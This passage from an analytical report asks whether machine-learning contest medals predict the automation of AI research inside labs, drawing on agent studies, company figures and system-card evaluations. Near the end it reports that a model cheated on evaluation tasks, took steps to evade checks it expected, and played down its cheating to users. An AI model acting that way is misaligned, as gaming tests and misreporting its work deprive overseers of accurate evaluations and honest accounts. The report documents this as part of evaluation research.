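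Kirgis and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days on each question, with $3,000 of model use and separate credits for GPUs. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People intervened to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline and request clearer writing. The engineering went better than predicted by most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand, who had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

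The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own, but the agents abandoned those ideas after weak tests. The agent studying personas planned to explore for 42 hours but stopped after five. The other agent considered six approaches to building a detector and ruled out all of them within 14 hours. It then argued that no such detector could work, which one reviewer called a huge leap from a few failed attempts.

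The agents had warning that their papers were poor. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, and one of these, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. Its criticisms overlapped heavily with the human experts' criticisms. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

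A second run, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on the question about tables, had many of the same problems. This agent found realistic data, which the first agent had mostly failed to use. But it used up the full $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out ideas and leaving little for a proper test of the best one.

The sample is very small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the poor experiments are well documented, and the human and AI reviewers found similar faults. This is good evidence that mid-2026 agents could complete the engineering of a research project without producing good research.

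Newer models have also fallen short on work without a simple score. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a benchmark of 25 research challenges in which agents had 12 hours and had to devise their own experiments and metrics. It reports that all five models tested missed the target. No people attempted the same challenges, so the result gives little indication of how far the models were from human researchers.

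*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested agents on Epoch AI's ordinary work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of employees. The tasks go well beyond AI research, so these results are only indirect evidence about it.

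### The case that research is mostly optimisation

The main reply is that agents can automate much of AI research without doing what Kirgis and colleagues asked of them. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that AI research consists largely of optimising software, testing ways to train models and building interfaces, and that much of this is software engineering. If so, contest tasks resemble a large share of the real work.

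In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reports that most of the people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems, and concludes that AI has automated a major component of AI research. His evidence is anecdotal and he has a stake in the industry, but the agents' success with the engineering in Kirgis and colleagues' study is consistent with his conclusion.

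Agents have also made progress on AI research tasks that have a clear score. PostTrainBench measures how well an agent can improve a small language model through further training. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark quotes the benchmark's developers, who found that scores rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 in about six months. Kirgis and colleagues list other examples where agents outperformed human experts, including training small language models faster and using a weak model to help train a stronger one.

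An AI company could benefit from faster engineering even if its agents never wrote a good paper, but the size of the benefit depends on how much other work remains. Suppose engineering takes 70% of the time on a project, and AI does it ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37 of the original time, a speed-up of 2.7 times. Even if engineering took no time, the speed-up would be only 3.3 times, because people would still have to do the other 30%.

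Faster engineering might reduce that 30% too, because a team that can test ten ideas in a day does not need to be as good at guessing which one will work. Compute still limits how much a team can test, since large training runs remain expensive however quickly an agent writes the code. More search also has diminishing returns. On some simpler MLS-Bench tasks, extra attempts helped at first but soon stopped helping. On a harder deep-learning task, they never raised the agent's score to the level of the best human method.

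AI has also proved major open results in mathematics. These results are hard to dismiss as tuning, because an unfinished proof has no score that rises steadily as it improves. They are strong evidence that AI can produce new ideas.

The mathematical results leave out some of the same stages of research that contests do. Mathematicians had already chosen the problems, and a finished proof is either valid or not. In machine learning, an idea can work on one model and fail on the next, and finding out may take weeks of computing time.

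### Length, feedback or a difference in kind

Whether contest results can predict automated research depends on what causes the remaining gap. There are three main possibilities, and each predicts a different pattern of failure:

| Cause of the gap | Agents would fail at | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Long tasks, even with a reliable score | Models that can work productively for longer |
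| Feedback | Tasks without a cheap, reliable score, even short ones | Better ways to judge unfinished research |
| A difference in kind | Tasks that need new ideas or research judgement, even short ones with a score | Abilities that contests do not measure |

Task length matters. Medal rates are lowest in MLE-bench's longest contests, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed only 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But Kirgis and colleagues' agents gave up on their main ideas early and had money left, so lack of time was not their only problem. Longer tasks also tend to have vaguer goals, so poor feedback could explain a lower success rate on them.

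The results in mathematics favour feedback as the explanation, since agents have done very well on extremely hard problems whose answers people can check. But agents still fell short of the best human methods on InnovationEval and MLS-Bench, even though both had measurable goals. Each test of an idea took so many resources that an agent could run only a few. The resources needed to get feedback may therefore matter as much as whether feedback is available.

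A permanent difference in kind looks less likely. The strongest models on MLS-Bench did about as well when told to invent as when told to tune, and a page of advice changed several of Codex's habits. Models have also become better at learning from experience. Kirgis and colleagues cited a test in which leading models failed to get better at a complex board game even after 30 attempts. Ou has since found that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten games (*AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*). This result weakens the case that agents cannot learn from failed attempts, although a board game gives much clearer feedback than a research project.

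The evidence so far best fits the explanation that agents' judgement falls short when feedback is scarce or hard to get. Agents had plausible ideas but often tested them badly or gave them up too soon. Current studies cannot confirm this explanation because the projects agents failed at were long, lacked a reliable score and needed new ideas, so any of these could have caused the failures.

Researchers could separate the causes by setting several versions of the same problem. For the question about tables, four versions might give agents and human researchers either a day or two weeks, with or without a reliable score for any detector they build. Repeating all four with a problem that a known method can solve would show how much the need for a new idea matters. Experts would grade every result without knowing whether a person or an agent produced it.

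If agents fell behind people mainly in the two-week versions, success in longer contests would be a useful early sign of automated research. If they fell behind whenever there was no score, contest trends would help forecast automation only in areas of research where progress can be measured easily and reliably. If they fell behind mainly when the problem needed a new idea, even in one-day versions with a score, medal rates could reach their maximum long before agents could do the research.

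Running the same versions with each new generation of models would show whether the gap is closing. The set of problems should include some that human researchers tried and abandoned. InnovationEval and the study by Kirgis and colleagues compared agents with human work that had succeeded or was good enough to submit to a leading conference, which makes ordinary researchers look more reliable than they are.

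## Whether competition results come before automation inside AI laboratories

A leading indicator has to move before the outcome it predicts. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much of their own research AI does, which allow a rough test of whether competition results came before the lower grades of automation. Nobody can test this for the highest grade yet, because people still direct the research. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its staff set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

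### Medal rates and company figures

This table lists the leading undisputed medal rates on MLE-bench alongside what AI companies reported for the same months. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

| Date | Medal rate | Automation inside AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | 17.1% | – |
| May 2025 | 31.6% | – |
| Jul 2025 | – | Many technical staff spend much of their time using AI tools |
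| Sep 2025 | 35.1% | – |
| Nov 2025 | – | Claude matches researchers' judgement on the next step 51% of the time |
| Dec 2025 | 56.4% | – |
| Feb 2026 | 61.3% | Claude leads under 1% of Anthropic's research and development work |
| Mar 2026 | – | OpenAI's agents complete 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks |
| Apr 2026 | – | Claude matches researchers' judgement on the next step 64% of the time |
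| Jun 2026 | – | Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code |
| Aug 2026 | 73.3–80.0% | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development work |
| Sep 2026 | – | Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code; OpenAI announces an "automated research intern" |
| Oct 2026 | 72.4–78.2% | OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks |

The July 2025 entry comes from Toner and colleagues' write-up of an expert workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The 80% code share and the results on research steps are from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The task rates are from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which summarises a November report by OpenAI. In September, Anthropic published the share of work that Claude leads, and it published the 90%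 code share in an October securities filing.

Nearly all of these figures come from companies measuring themselves. Toner and colleagues warn that such disclosures are patchy and that companies may consider investors when choosing what to share.

### How the companies measure automation

OpenAI's task rates are the most similar to benchmark scores. The company explained in September that an AI classifier examines agents' sessions, estimates how long a person would have needed for each task and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which probably tilts the sample towards work that is easy to check. The 23% and 46% figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

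These rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. EconoTimes reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If researchers delegated the two tasks equally often, the overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 80% of the tasks, the overall rate would be 68%, even if no agent had improved. Monitoring was among the uses that grew notably at OpenAI between January and August, so a change in the mix of tasks may explain part of the rise from 23% to 46%. But researchers may also have responded to better agents by giving them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

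Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its work Claude leads. Since a task counts only if Claude does more than half of the work, gradual improvement can look sudden. For example, if Claude did 45% of the work on every task in February and 55% in August, the share of tasks it led would jump from 0% to 100%, although its contribution would have grown by only ten percentage points.

The share of code written by AI is easier to measure but harder to interpret. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might still write 100 while directing an agent that writes another 900. AI would then write 90% of the code without replacing any of the code the engineer used to write.

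Anthropic's progress looks very different when measured by the speed of its research rather than by how much of its code Claude writes. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, but it did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

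In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced the goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 it said it had met the goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate and allows for human help. In the six months before the September statement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

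OpenAI also measures how long its agents run, counting eight hours as a workday. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some were spending up to $23,000 by November. These figures are good evidence of rapid adoption, but an agent can run for eight hours without producing a useful result.

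Anthropic's test of research judgement comes closest to measuring what contests leave out. It compared Claude's choice of the next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% to 64% in five months, which suggests that judgement is improving too. But choosing one step is a much smaller job than deciding over several weeks whether a line of research is still worth pursuing.

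### Which moved first

Competition medals did not come before the automation of assigned engineering tasks. When the CSET workshop met in July 2025, the best agents won medals in about a third of contests. One machine learning researcher at the workshop said that AI could do some well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading AI company described using internal tools to generate about a thousand environments for training future models. The following month, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found that AI was radically changing the work of software developers.

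For more independent work, medals appear to have come first. One way to estimate the lead is to find when the medal rate reached the same percentage as each company figure:

| Company figure | Date | Medal rate reached that level | Medals' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks | Mar 2026 | By Oct 2024 | At least 17 months |
| 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks | Oct 2026 | Sep 2025 | 13 months |
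| 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks | Mar 2026 | Oct 2024–May 2025 | 10–17 months |
| 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks | Oct 2026 | Sep–Dec 2025 | 10–13 months |
| Claude leads 26% of work | Aug 2026 | Oct 2024–May 2025 | 15–22 months |
| Claude writes 80% of code | Jun 2026 | Aug 2026 at the earliest | At least 2 months behind |

Medals appear to lead the automation of short research tasks by about a year, but this estimate depends on matching equal percentages and on which contests are in the benchmark. There is no reason to match equal percentages, since winning medals in 46% of contests need not take the same ability as completing 46% of research tasks. On MLE-bench's 15 hardest contests alone, agents' medal rate passed 23% between September and December 2025, and 46% between February and August 2026. This would shorten the lead over OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks to three to six months at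 23% and two to eight months at 46%.

A statistical model cannot recover the lead from these figures either. Let m(t) be the log-odds of a medal in month t, and y(t) the log-odds that an OpenAI agent completes a two-to-four-hour task. If automation follows medals after a lag of L months, then

y(t) = α + βm(t − L),

where α and β are unknown constants. If m rises in a straight line by b a month, this becomes

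y(t) = α − βbL + βm(t).

The lag only ever appears in the combination α − βbL, so a forecaster can choose any lag and adjust α to compensate.

For example, the earlier medal trend of 0.126 a month and OpenAI's rates of 23% and 46% give β a value of about 1.19. A lag of zero fits both rates perfectly if α is −1.91, and so does a lag of twelve months if α is −0.11. A lag of minus twelve months, which would mean that medals follow automation by a year, also fits perfectly if α is −3.70. More data of the same kind would not show which lag is correct if both series kept rising in straight lines.

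Changes in pace are more informative. If medals lead automation by six months, automation should speed up about six months after medals do. Medal rates rose quickly in late 2025, from 35.1% in September to 56.4% in December. The share of work that Claude leads then grew rapidly between February and August 2026, which could be the same acceleration several months later. But the all-or-nothing threshold may exaggerate the growth in Claude's share, and more teams were entering MLE-bench in late 2025, which may have exaggerated the rise in medals.

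Better models could also have caused both changes. METR's index of Anthropic's models began rising faster in October 2025, at about the same time as medal rates. Better models would help agents win contests immediately, while researchers might need several months to learn what to delegate to them. Medal rates would then rise before automation without causing it. They could still serve as a leading indicator, but the delay would depend on how quickly a company adopts new models, which could change.

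Staff at AI companies also get new models before their public release, whereas most teams that enter MLE-bench have to wait. Suppose a company's staff start using a model in February, the company releases it in April, and an outside team publishes the model's medal rate in June. The medal rate would then appear four months after the automation it is supposed to predict.

However, companies are slow to publish their own figures. Anthropic did not publish its estimate for February 2026 until September, when MLEvolve's February medal rate had already been public for months. Competition results may therefore give people outside the companies useful early information, even when they do not come before the automation itself.

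### Programming contests

Programming contests are another comparison, and they are more directly linked to the outcome because they test the ability to write code. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, holds an annual final in heuristic programming. Competitors write programs for an optimisation problem too hard to solve perfectly, and the best score wins. This is closer to a Kaggle contest than to an ordinary programming contest, where a solution is usually either right or wrong.

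An OpenAI system came second in AtCoder's heuristic final in July 2025 and first in 2026. An Nvidia system outscored every human contestant at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. Over the same period, AI came to write most of the code at some leading companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a 2026 figure of 50% for new code at Google, and Anthropic's figure was 80% by June 2026.

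AI took second place at AtCoder before any of these reports of it writing half or more of a company's code. The outright wins came in the year when AI was already writing about half of Google's new code and most of Anthropic's. Forecasters would have had some warning if they had treated a near-win as the signal, but little or none if they had waited for first place.

First place is a poor signal because a company can automate ordinary coding with an agent that writes adequate code cheaply, even if it is not the best programmer in the world. The same is probably true of Kaggle, where an agent could be useful for routine model building long before it could win gold medals. Setting the threshold below first place gives earlier warning but increases the risk of false alarms.

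These results are scattered across different companies, so they cannot show that OpenAI's contest success came before automation at OpenAI. A better test would compare one company's contest results each month with the share of its code written by AI.

### How OpenAI uses contest scores

OpenAI uses contests as one of several tests of whether a model could speed up AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model in April, defines "High" capability in this area as equivalent to a strong mid-career research engineer. It describes four tests:

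- **MLE-Bench** measures the medal rate on 30 Kaggle contests, chosen from those with less than 50 GB of data and a difficulty estimate of under ten hours.
- **Monorepo-Bench** asks the model to reproduce changes to a large internal codebase.
- **The debugging test** contains 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix.
- **OpenAI-Proof Q&A** asks for the causes of 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day.

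GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 Thinking on MLE-Bench, but its median debugging score of 50.5% was not a significant improvement. A new model can therefore do better in contests without a significant improvement in research debugging. On OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the best of the three models compared scored 5.8%. That score is less informative because OpenAI later found that some problems in its collection could not be solved under the test conditions.

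The sentence in the April document that rules out "High" capability names GPT-5.4 Thinking, not GPT-5.5, probably because OpenAI carried the sentence over from an earlier document. OpenAI was clearer in July, when its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached "High".

OpenAI also changed the tests in July. It dropped Monorepo-Bench, which was becoming saturated, and OpenAI-Proof Q&A. It added one test of writing fast low-level code for its own hardware and two of improving language models. In the first of those two, called NanoGPT, an agent with one H100 GPU tries to reduce the time needed to train a small model to a set standard. Its score is

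(t₀ − t)/t₀,

where t₀ is the original training time and t is the new one. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means that it cuts the time by almost three-quarters. OpenAI cautions that the test does not show whether a model could design and run training at the scale of its leading models.

The second test is a shorter version of PostTrainBench. An agent has five hours to improve a small language model, and its score is

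(S − S₀)/(S₁ − S₀),

where S is the improved model's result, S₀ is the result before training and S₁ is that of a reference version that a professional team has already trained to follow instructions. Scores below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 count as 1. GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller sibling Terra did better than GPT-5.5, but they often fell back on a few familiar strategies.

OpenAI still tests agents on contest problems, but it has changed the test so much that the new results can't be used to extend the medal trend. MLE-Bench Revised has 72 problems, some from the original benchmark and others from 2025 and 2026. An agent can make up to three submissions and see how each scores on the hidden test data. OpenAI then ranks the agent's solution against strong solutions that an AI harness produced with extra computing power.

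A percentile on this test therefore means something different from a percentile on Kaggle. An agent at the 60th percentile has beaten 60% of the AI-made solutions, which might be enough for first place among human teams or only for 200th. The agent also gets test-set feedback from its three scored submissions. OpenAI says this version is closer to saturation than the original but gives more useful information. Both could be true if the reference solutions separate strong models better than medals do, but being closer to saturation means the test may not stay useful for long.

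OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol for an outside opinion. METR found an unusually high rate of cheating on its software tasks and did not consider the resulting time horizon a robust measurement. Based on other results and incident reports from OpenAI, it still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

The UK AI Security Institute tested models for cheating with its ImpossibleMLEBench, a set of contest-like machine learning tasks with impossibly high target scores. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected. It also often played down or left out its cheating in messages to the user, while describing it as cheating in its own reasoning.

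OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, keeps the same set of tests, including MLE-Bench Revised. Astra scored 78.05% on debugging (32 of the 41 bugs), far above GPT-5.5's score in April but below OpenAI's indicative threshold for "High". The system card does not compare contest results with that threshold.

The order of these results weakly supports the idea that contest results improve before automation inside laboratories. The contest score rose in April while debugging hardly changed, and debugging then improved in July and September. But this is one sequence of models from one company, and debugging might have improved for unrelated reasons, such as a change in training.

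Google DeepMind has also kept its assessment separate from contest success. In October, when leading agents were winning medals in about three-quarters of MLE-bench's contests, it judged that Gemini 4 Argon had not reached the company's research thresholds.

### Measures closer to the work

Participants in the CSET workshop wanted better evidence than benchmarks provide. Toner and colleagues conclude that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. They accept that benchmarks may be leading indicators, because a model must be able to do a task before a company can rely on it for that task. Information about how companies use AI reflects real work but tends to become available only after the change has happened.

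Chan, Padarath and colleagues, working with the research institute GovAI, make a similar distinction and propose 14 metrics. Two of these test AI on research tasks and so may lead automation. Most of the others measure what has already changed inside companies or how well people can oversee it. The table gives some of the main alternatives to contest scores, with a way in which each could mislead:

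| Metric | Possible sign of automation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | AI alone does better than mixed teams | Results depend on the people's skill and the tasks |
| Researchers' use of time | People spend less time coding and running experiments | A new project can change how people spend their time |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI helps choose research priorities or training runs | Staff may misjudge how much its advice mattered |
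| Number of researchers | The company needs fewer people | It may automate work and keep hiring |
| Use of computing power | More of it goes to running AI for staff | Staff may use agents wastefully |
| Capital share of research spending | Compute takes a larger share of the budget | Larger training runs have the same effect |
| Permission lists | AI can take important actions without approval | A company may grant permission before AI is reliable |

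A single metric, such as capital share, is rarely enough to identify automation. If a company spends $300 million on researchers and $700 million on compute, compute is 70% of the total. Doubling the compute budget to train a larger model raises this share to 82%, even if researchers have handed no work to AI. But if researchers also spend less time running experiments and more of the compute goes to agents, automation becomes the more likely explanation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend combining metrics.

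They consider headcount, compute use and capital share relatively easy for companies to track. Trials take more effort because someone has to recruit skilled people and set comparable tasks. The trials are also hard to repeat fairly over several years because the human participants differ in skill.

METR has tested a way to make such trials easier. A conventional trial needs some participants to work without AI, which may be a problem once researchers depend on it. METR's pilot gave everyone AI and compared Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.6. If each new generation were compared with the last, the speed-ups could be multiplied together, so two successive gains of 1.8 times would imply a total gain of about 3.2 times. But the pilot used only one task with an easily measured result, so it shares some of the limitations of contests.

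Toner and colleagues also suggest tracking AI's progress up a ladder of research work. The lowest rung is software and hardware engineering, followed by conducting experiments, then proposing ideas and drawing lessons from results, and finally setting a strategy. Measuring how long AI takes to get from one rung to the next would be more informative than tracking one medal rate until it reaches its maximum, because it would show whether progress was spreading to work that competitions leave out.

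Toner and colleagues reported in January 2026 that they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Tests such as InnovationEval have since begun to cover the third, but the fourth remains the hardest to measure. One rough indication comes from OpenAI, which sorted the text its agents produced by type of research work. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total in August 2026. This may understate the agents' influence, since a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence while the code for an experiment takes thousands of lines.

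Toner and colleagues expect that evidence of progress on the upper rungs of the ladder may not appear until shortly before full automation. They also found that experts' forecasts rest on different assumptions about how AI research works, so better data might not settle whether progress will accelerate or level off.
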